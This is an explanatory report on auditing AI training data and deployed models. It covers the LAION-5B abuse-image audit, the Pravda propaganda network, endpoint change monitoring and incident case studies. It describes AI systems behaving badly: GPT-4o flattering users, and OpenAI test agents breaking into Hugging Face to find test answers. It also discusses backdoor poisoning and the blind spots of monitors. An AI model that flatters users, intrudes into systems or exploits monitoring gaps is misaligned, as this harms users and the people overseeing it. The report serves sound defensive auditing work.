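LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions, which the non-profit LAION published in 2022. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, these images came from a wide range of sources, including mainstream social media and popular pornography sites. There is no evidence that anybody published these images to tamper with a model.

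Thiel could not legally look at the images, so he had to find them without opening them. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. Select the links that LAION's own classifier had rated as unsafe.
2. Check them with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
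3. Send the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can view and verify such material.
4. Search the dataset for images whose embeddings are close to those of the verified ones.

The audit covered more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected cases of child sexual abuse material, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one confirmed case per 5.8 million entries in the full dataset, so an auditor checking entries at random would have needed to check about 17 million for a 95% chance of finding one. The audit found so many because child-protection organisations had spent years compiling lists of known images, but nobody has a comparable list of poisoned training examples.

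The audit was possible because LAION-5B was open, but it still took a long time. 404 Media reports that a user flagged a suspicious entry on Hugging Face in August 2022. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Thiel began his work in September 2023, after another researcher found an entry with a disturbing caption. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, sixteen months after the user's report. It complains that it heard about the findings from a journalist only a day before publication.

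LAION (2024) describes how it then produced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links. LAION already had hashes of its original images, which it had computed in early 2023 to defend against poisoning, in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues. It compared these with the supplied image hashes, which let it identify illegal images without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links and released the new version in August 2024, eight months after the withdrawal.

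LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, while Thiel's team described its own count as a significant undercount. LAION's limit applies only to images already on the lists, and even for those, an exact hash would miss an image that a website had resized. LAION also used its classifier and a list of keywords to remove about 65 million suspicious entries, or 1.1% of the dataset.

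Cleaning the copies that people had already downloaded was harder. LAION asked holders to delete or clean their copies but could not force them to. Publishing a cleaned list also created a risk, because anyone with the old list could compare the two and find the removed links. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of harmless links as well, so that the illegal ones would be hard to pick out. Holders of old copies could then delete everything that was missing from the new list. None of this changed models that developers had already trained, and as Fortune (2023) noted, it was not always clear which image generators derived from LAION's data.

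### Searching trillions of tokens

Auditing a text dataset first requires tools to count and search its contents. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built such tools and applied them to ten collections totalling more than 35 terabytes. They ran the counts on a single powerful machine, with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, and the searches on a separate cluster.

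"What's In My Big Data?", an audit of large text datasets, found that about half the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. Comparing full texts to find duplicates would have required over 800 gigabytes of memory for C4, a collection of 365 million web documents. The audit compared short hashes of the documents instead, although two different documents might occasionally share a hash. It also found documents with no text, leftover web-page code, and questions from tests used to evaluate models. Some document lengths were far more common than neighbouring ones, often because websites had generated many pages from one template.

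These collections contained a lot of repeated text and many documents of strange lengths, so neither is a strong sign of poisoning on its own. Auditors can learn more by comparing these counts between two versions of a dataset, because a new peak needs an explanation even if older peaks were harmless.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a faster way to search for exact phrases. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there, so all the positions where "extended warranty" begins are next to each other. The software finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the search range. In a text of a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 halvings for each end.

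The text and its index together take 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for the 5 trillion tokens the researchers indexed. The index can stay on disk, and counting a phrase in RedPajama took less than 20 milliseconds on average. At that speed, an auditor could count a million phrases in under six hours. The researchers can also combine separate indexes, so a developer could index each month's additions alone and look for phrases that had suddenly become common.

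*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to trace a model's answers back to its training data. The system looks for the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training text, then retrieves and ranks the documents that contain them. If the training data for the general-purpose model behind the retailer's assistant were public, the retailer could use such a system to look for possible sources of a sentence about warranties. A match would not prove that the document caused the answer, because the model could have learned the same claim from other pages that worded it differently.

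Small changes in wording can defeat an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other documents also contained. An attacker who reworded every poisoned document would probably cause the same problem.

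### Storage, law and missing data

Auditors who want to compare versions have to store the old ones. SHA-256 hashes for LAION-5B would take up about 190 gigabytes, while the images take up several hundred terabytes. The hashes would show that an image had changed but not what it used to look like. Carlini and colleagues had to compare embeddings for LAION-400M because nobody had saved the original files.

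Text takes less space, but storing many versions of it still requires a lot. The largest collection that Elazar and colleagues studied, mC4-en, contains 2.7 trillion tokens in 14.7 terabytes. An auditor who saved a full copy and an infini-gram index every month would need about 400 terabytes for a year. Storing only the changes would take much less, but web pages often change in trivial ways, such as a new date or menu, and each slightly different copy has a different hash, so it would count as a new document.

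Most of the available tools also cover only part of what developers train on. All ten collections in *What's In My Big Data?* were in English, but the Wikipedia estimates suggest that attackers may find other languages easier to target. Some tools also work on only one type of data, such as lists of known images for pictures or phrase searches for text.

The law restricts who can check the images in a dataset. In the United States, most institutions may not view child abuse images even to confirm that a dataset contains them, so Thiel's team relied on colleagues in Canada. Legal material can also raise privacy problems. During its review, LAION received 399 links from Human Rights Watch to pages that might reveal private information about children, and removed those it found in the dataset. Copyright discourages dataset publishers from distributing the original images, so outsiders often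 cannot get a reference version.

The biggest obstacle is that many developers do not disclose their training data. Elazar and colleagues complained in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had revealed little about its sources, size or contents. Even open collections may differ from the data a model was trained on. The researchers linked nine of their ten collections to particular models, but in six cases the model's developers had used a different version or private data. An outsider who finds poison in a public collection therefore still doesn't know whether the developer's filters removed it.

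### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and officials. They published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The Decoder reports that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests people were not the main audience. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" referred more cautiously to a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

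In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) and the Alliance both attributed this to training, but the NewsGuard passage that Meduza quotes refers to "retrieved data". A chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it has just found, even if it learned nothing from the network in training.

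The remedy depends on whether the model got a story from web search or from its training data. A provider can block the websites from search results immediately, but may have to retrain the model to remove what it has learned. An auditor can help identify the source by asking the same questions with web search turned off. The date of the story also helps, because a model cannot have learned about a story from training data collected before the story appeared.

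The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for evidence that models had been trained on content from the Pravda network. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl contained 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. To test whether a model had memorised specific texts, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the opening sentence of an article and let it continue.

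They could not properly test Pravda's articles this way, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of them. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster. It did not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

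DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT article is good evidence that a model memorised one piece of propaganda, but it is not good evidence that this changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. The result for Reliable Russian News suggests that filters may remove much of what Common Crawl collects, though a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

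Chance and web design also affect what reaches a model. The researchers checked several sites belonging to Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, and found that Common Crawl had saved empty pages because the sites used JavaScript to load their articles, and Common Crawl's software does not run JavaScript. An auditor who opened the sites in a browser would have seen propaganda that was not in the archive.

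DFRLab invites a comparison between the 40,000 Pravda pages and the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. Those documents taught a model to respond to a trigger phrase, and no clean text taught it to respond differently, whereas training data usually contains a great deal of accurate reporting to counter a false story about Ukraine. DFRLab expects a stronger effect in languages with less training text, which seems plausible but is untested. Even if a newer model repeated one of the network's stories with web search turned off, an auditor would still have to work out whether it had learned the story from Pravda or from the state media that Pravda copies.

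## What monitoring of deployed models has found

Researchers have tested or monitored more than 200 commercial endpoints and found dozens of apparent changes in the models behind them. Only one change clearly matches a provider's public announcement, and nobody has shown that any resulted from tampering.

### Early studies of ChatGPT and other services

Commercial AI services were already changing before chatbots became popular. In *How Did the Model Change?* (2022), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested services for simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the study found significant shifts in a third of the services.

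The same three researchers attracted far more attention with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but by June it only answered yes or no.

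News coverage was more dramatic because the first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. In *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, Confino (2023) reported that correct answers fell from 98% to 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even when the March version listed the divisors to try, it usually did not do the divisions. Fine-tuning had apparently changed GPT-4's default guess.

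The revised paper's figures largely support this objection. In June, GPT-4 identified 12 of the 500 primes and 499 of the 500 composites. Those answers score 2% on primes alone and 51% on the full set. The March score of 84.0% seems harder to explain, because a model that always guessed "prime" would score 50%. The choice of composites probably accounts for the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so a model can recognise them from the last digit. If the March version still got 98% of the primes right, it got about 70% of the composites right, which is slightly more than it would get by checking only the last digit.

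A change in behaviour can break a product. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 tended to add ordinary text around its code, which would stop a program that ran the output directly. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes OpenAI employees saying in July 2023 that most metrics had improved but performance on some tasks might get worse.

The study compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled, so it did not detect a secret change. But it shows that an ordinary update can cause a very large fall in a test score. The retailer therefore can't treat the size of a change as evidence of tampering.

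### Hosts compared with published weights

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues used model equality testing to check 31 endpoints from nine providers, each serving one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could generate trustworthy reference answers themselves. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, which many hosts routinely use. The researchers set the false alarm rate at 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint if at least half the repeats detected a difference.

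Eleven endpoints failed, where fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. The failures were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks's four and one of Replicate's two. All the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed.

Some of the differences were large. On passages from Wikipedia, the MMD between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and the published weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the reference answers. When the researchers asked for three continuations of a passage about a book, all three from Perplexity named the same publisher and year. A server with the correct weights could produce this effect if it used a lower temperature than requested, so the difference does not show that Perplexity had substituted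 another model.

The differences did not always make the models worse at their tasks. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed techniques that could alter a model's output. Fireworks reused stored answers to similar questions, and Together quantised some models but still passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, and states that no provider saw the results before publication. A pass does not prove that a host used the published weights unaltered, because the test had less statistical power here than in the laboratory. Most endpoints returned text without marking the tokens, so the researchers had to compare individual characters.

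The tests were run in a single round, so they could not show whether the eleven endpoints had changed or had always differed from Meta's weights.

### Checking log probabilities every hour

To find out when endpoints change, Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log probabilities of 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They sent the prompt "x" every hour and collected over 1.7 million responses. Each hour they compared an endpoint's latest 24 replies with the 24 before them, using the average difference in log probabilities, S. They reported a change only if S met two conditions:

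- It was above 1.0, which means that the tokens' probabilities had changed by an average factor of about 2.7.
- It was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 comparisons.

The researchers chose this strict rule because they had no list of real changes to check their alarms against. The rule prevents most false alarms but misses many changes that the method could detect in the laboratory. If somebody altered a model for three hours, only 3 of the 24 replies would show it, and S would pass 1.0 only if the alteration had changed the probabilities by a factor of nearly 3,000. A model that moved by 0.5 every day for a month would also go undetected, because the rule compares each day only with the one before.

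The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The tracking time in the table is how long the researchers followed each endpoint, summed over all of a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Tracking time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
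| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

The absence of detected changes in OpenAI's endpoints is unlikely to be luck. At the average rate, they would have had about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. Hyperbolic's endpoints also showed no changes, but this is weak evidence that they are more stable than average, because they were tracked so briefly that the chance of seeing none at the average rate would be about 20%. Both calculations assume that changes happen independently, but one software update can affect many endpoints at once.

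Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Assuming the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints served only proprietary models, open-weight models still changed about four times as often, at 1.1 changes per year compared with 0.3. Customers of these hosts can inspect the published weights, but they cannot tell from them what the host is running.

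The researchers asked four providers about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, but Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. Its answer makes an innocent explanation more plausible in general but does not confirm one for any particular alarm.

OpenAI introduced a 16-token minimum for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked monitoring with single-token requests there, but its own service still accepted shorter requests. An auditor could also request 16 tokens and use only the first, which would raise the cost of hourly checks from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year at the researchers' prices.

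### Checking text every day

B3IT looks for prompts with two almost equally likely first tokens and doesn't need log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues considered 93 endpoints for monitoring and found at least one suitable prompt on 53 of them. Every day for 23 days, they collected three replies to each of up to five prompts per endpoint. They reported a persistent change if the average distance from the reference replies stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

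Eight endpoints met this condition. An unchanged endpoint with five evenly tied prompts is very unlikely to exceed 0.5 by chance four days in a row. But the ties depend partly on varying server load, so moving a model to a quieter server might break the ties without changing the weights.

One alarm had a clear explanation. On 29 January, according to Together's public changelog, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other alarms came from copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had announced a switch from that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the researchers guess from the timing that the other two hosts may have done the same.

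Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. The studies covered different endpoints and used different alarm rules, so the higher rate does not show that changes became more common. The B3IT rate may be too low, because its rule could not detect a change in the first or last few days, or one that the provider reversed within four days.

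The 40 endpoints without a suitable prompt were not monitored. Even the researchers' more thorough search of 131 endpoints found no suitable prompt for 29 of them. Deterministic servers have fewer such prompts, so the endpoints this method can monitor may not be typical of the rest.

### Repeating old tests

An auditor can repeat an old test to see whether its conclusions still hold, instead of monitoring continuously. Facchini (2026) did this in *Auditing a Moving Target* with a bias test that asked models whether to invest in start-ups, and how much. The pitches were identical except for the founders' names and universities. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

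By the second round, providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for founders from elite universities was about four fifths as large as before. Every model in every round, including the replacements for the retired models, favoured these founders, though by varying amounts.

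Two measurements a year apart cannot show when the surviving model changed or how many times. Facchini separates version drift, in which a provider changes how it serves the same model, from product drift, in which the name comes to refer to another model or stops working. A customer who sees only the answers may be unable to tell which has happened.

Weaker evidence comes from smaller tests. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate other models. The main effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is too large to be chance, but a fault in the experimenters' software could also produce eight exact zeros, and OpenAI has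 not confirmed an update.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed its infrastructure. Since a model can write different code for the same prompt, a single failure is very weak evidence of such a change.

### Alarms without answers

The log probability and B3IT studies together raised 45 alarms, and a public record directly explains one of them. The other 44 may all be real changes, but the researchers had no list of the changes providers had made, so they could not calculate a false alarm rate or count the changes they missed.

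Two monitors that watch the same endpoints could give a rough estimate of how many changes both miss. Suppose the first detects 20 changes and the second detects 15, including 10 of the first monitor's 20. The second monitor detected half of the first monitor's changes, so it probably detected about half of all changes, which puts the total at about 30. Together the monitors detected 25, so they missed about five. This estimate is reliable only if the monitors' detections are independent. Log probability tracking and B3IT both examine only the first token, so they would tend to miss the same changes, and the estimate would be too low.

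The lack of confirmed tampering is also weak evidence that tampering is rare. The monitors cannot distinguish an insider's edit from an approved one, and a small backdoor might never raise S above 1.0. They also tested the endpoints that developers use, where the system prompt and filters may differ from those in a company's own chatbot.

### What providers could disclose

Auditors could explain more alarms if providers recorded their changes publicly. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models.

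| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Documents a model name that refers to one fixed version | 5 |
| Documents changes in behaviour for each version | 3 |
| Lists the version that each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the one it evaluated | 0 |

One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. The changelogs mostly covered new models and prices, so they often would not explain an alarm on an existing model. But DeepSeek's changelog listed ten releases under the name deepseek-chat in 19 months, so an auditor monitoring that name should have expected an alarm about every two months and could have matched each one to a release.

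Version pinning, or requesting a fixed version instead of a general name, lets an auditor rule out planned upgrades as the cause of a detected change. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. But pinning may not keep everything around the weights constant. Abraham and Bucknall note, for example, that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Once a provider retires a pinned version, the auditor can no longer collect more reference answers from it.

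Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents. An auditor can record the hash and use it to request the same version later. This confirms that the hash has not changed, but the auditor still has to trust that Replicate runs the version it identifies. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together disclosed the precision at which it served each model.

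Access to log probabilities would let auditors monitor more endpoints cheaply and date a change more precisely, but would rarely reveal its cause. Some auditors may also need permission to benchmark models, because six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it, for example by restricting the use of their models to develop competing products. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, although it had the highest percentage score for transparency in the study.

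The retailer could use its contract to ask the host for all three kinds of information. Suppose the host then announces a software update for 3 June, and the log probabilities shift that afternoon and again on 9 June. The retailer should investigate the 9 June shift first, because the host announced nothing that would explain it. It should still run its regression suite after the 3 June shift, since an insider could hide an unauthorised change in the announced update.

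## Incidents in which deployed systems changed

Outside monitors can seldom find out why an endpoint changed. Companies occasionally explain, usually because users have complained. Most of the accounts below therefore come from companies describing their own mistakes, and outsiders can confirm few of the details.

### Grok's altered instructions

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, explained three episodes in 2025 by changes to the instructions that accompany users' questions on X. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the chatbot briefly censored certain sources in February. These were sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction because Grok would show them its system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote that an employee had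 added it without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out. It is unclear how long the instruction had been in place. One employee had evidently been able to change what every user received without a second person's approval.

xAI dated the second change precisely. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it wrote that an unauthorised modification at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Users noticed the same day, and xAI published its explanation the following night. Whoever made the change had got round the company's review process, and its automated systems had not stopped the answers. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review,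 and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or release any access records.

Finding the altered prompt did not show which answers it had affected. Soon afterwards, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted at the time that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May change was responsible.

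The new measures did not prevent a third episode. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and users shared the posts widely. In its apology, xAI blamed an update to the code around the model, not the model itself. The update restored old instructions that made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones, and was active for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and reversed changes to the prompt.

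If xAI's explanations are accurate, the February and May changes were tampering, because somebody made them deliberately and without authority. The February employee apparently meant to help, which shows that tampering need not be malicious. The July update was a mistake.

Hashing Grok's weights would not have revealed the February, May or July changes. Comparing the live prompt with the last approved text every few minutes could have caught the February and May changes quickly, provided that the person editing the prompt could not also edit the approved copy. It would have missed the July update if xAI had approved it. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders object to bad instructions, but they still cannot confirm that the server is using the published text.

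### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI approved the change that caused its best-known behavioural failure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

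The company watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company therefore took about three days to identify the problem and another two to remove it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One change added a reward signal based on users' "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" ratings to reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

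A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. These numbers are invented, but a developer could similarly raise the weight several times without seeing a problem and then see the model's preference reverse.

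OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. A small number of real users seemed to like the new model in a trial, but this was hardly independent evidence, because people tend to like being flattered. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI trusted the user trial over the testers and later called this the wrong decision.

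Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when metrics look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but promised to announce even small updates in future.

An auditor who checked the new weights against a record of approvals would have found nothing wrong. The case also makes the feedback attack described by Banerjee and Aarne more plausible, because ordinary users unintentionally helped push a model towards flattery through the same kind of ratings that an attacker could manipulate. The retailer trains on customer ratings every month, so it should test whether its assistant still gives customers unwelcome answers when necessary, such as that a sofa is too wide for their door.

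### Three overlapping faults in Claude

For several weeks in 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers although nobody had changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that served the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers meant for very long inputs received short ones | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 4–18 September |
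| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration | 4–12 September |

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

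Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Some of the first complaints may have been unrelated to the fault, because any popular service has some dissatisfied users.

Chauvin and colleagues cite the case as one in which faults went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of requests at their peak. For the first 24 days, however, the share was only about 0.8%. At that rate, an outside auditor would have needed about 370 requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, compared with 18 at the peak. The auditor would also have had to recognise that the answer was worse.

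Repeating requests in one conversation would have helped less than these figures suggest. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so the server that answered a user's first question was likely to answer the follow-up questions too. Some users therefore had a long run of bad answers while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. An auditor who sends all the test questions in one session might sample only one server. Starting a new session for each question should sample more of them.

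Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that makes an error and then corrects it will pass a test that scores only the final answer. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Each fault also had different symptoms on different types of hardware, so there was no single pattern to find.

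In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 it believed it had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second, deeper bug in the compiler. Whether this bug appeared depended partly on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. An investigator who looked only for faulty code added in late August would have missed the role of the deleted workaround.

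The stored weights could have passed a hash check throughout. A method like TOPLOC, which compares the model's internal values, would probably also have missed the compiler bug, because the error arose later, when the server was choosing tokens.

On 9 September, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted a notice in which Anthropic described the problems as resolved. The later postmortem shows that the company reversed a change to another model, Opus 3, on 12 September and was still distributing the routing fix after that. In the notice, Anthropic also rejected users' suspicion that it had made its models worse to save money, which no outside test could have confirmed or ruled out.

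Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and it said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating users' reports without reading their private conversations.

### Interference with training

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with model training in a research project. The company said the intern's actions had not affected its commercial products or large language models. Some people had claimed online that the interference involved more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, which the company called exaggerated.

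In its statement, ByteDance did not say who noticed the problem, how long that took or which checks had failed. The company had dismissed the intern in August, and it informed his university and industry bodies. In November it sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The public record is mainly ByteDance's accusation, so the case is better evidence that companies worry about insiders than of how to catch them.

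None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of someone poisoning a production model's training data in 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is the propaganda article that DFRLab found Llama 3.1 had memorised. Attempts may still have gone unnoticed, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data.

### Checking for tampering after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Everyone who had recently downloaded a model from Hugging Face still needed to know whether the agents had altered it.

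The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. The company detected them through its own monitoring, which used a language model to sort security alerts and link related ones. It could have detected them sooner, because several security tools had raised alerts whose priority stayed too low, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), an Italian technology company's summary of Hugging Face's later report. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July.

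In that announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. It made a stronger claim about its container images (packaged server software) and published software packages, which it described as "verified clean". The company had not finished assessing whether the intrusion affected customers' or partners' data, and it gave no details of how it had checked the public models.

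A fuller report on 27 July let outsiders see the basis for some of the conclusions. The table draws on noze's summary and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| What Hugging Face examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Container images and packages, compared with their expected hashes | All matched |
| Commits, branches and automated workflows in its source code | No unauthorised changes, although the agents had obtained permission to make them |
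| An internal database and network records | The agents had read the database; no sign that they had written to it or copied it in bulk |

Hugging Face also concluded that the agents had read five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. This conclusion seems to rest on its reconstruction of what the agents did. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as referring to about 17,600 actions that it was "able to recover".

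The matching hashes show that the packages had not changed, provided that the agents could not alter the expected hashes. A search of the logs supports only a weaker conclusion, because the logs may be incomplete and investigators may not recognise what they see. Some of the agents' traffic was encoded. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets in that traffic, and investigators found the rest after working out how to decode it. A company that stopped after the first search could have honestly reported that it had no evidence of the other three quarters.

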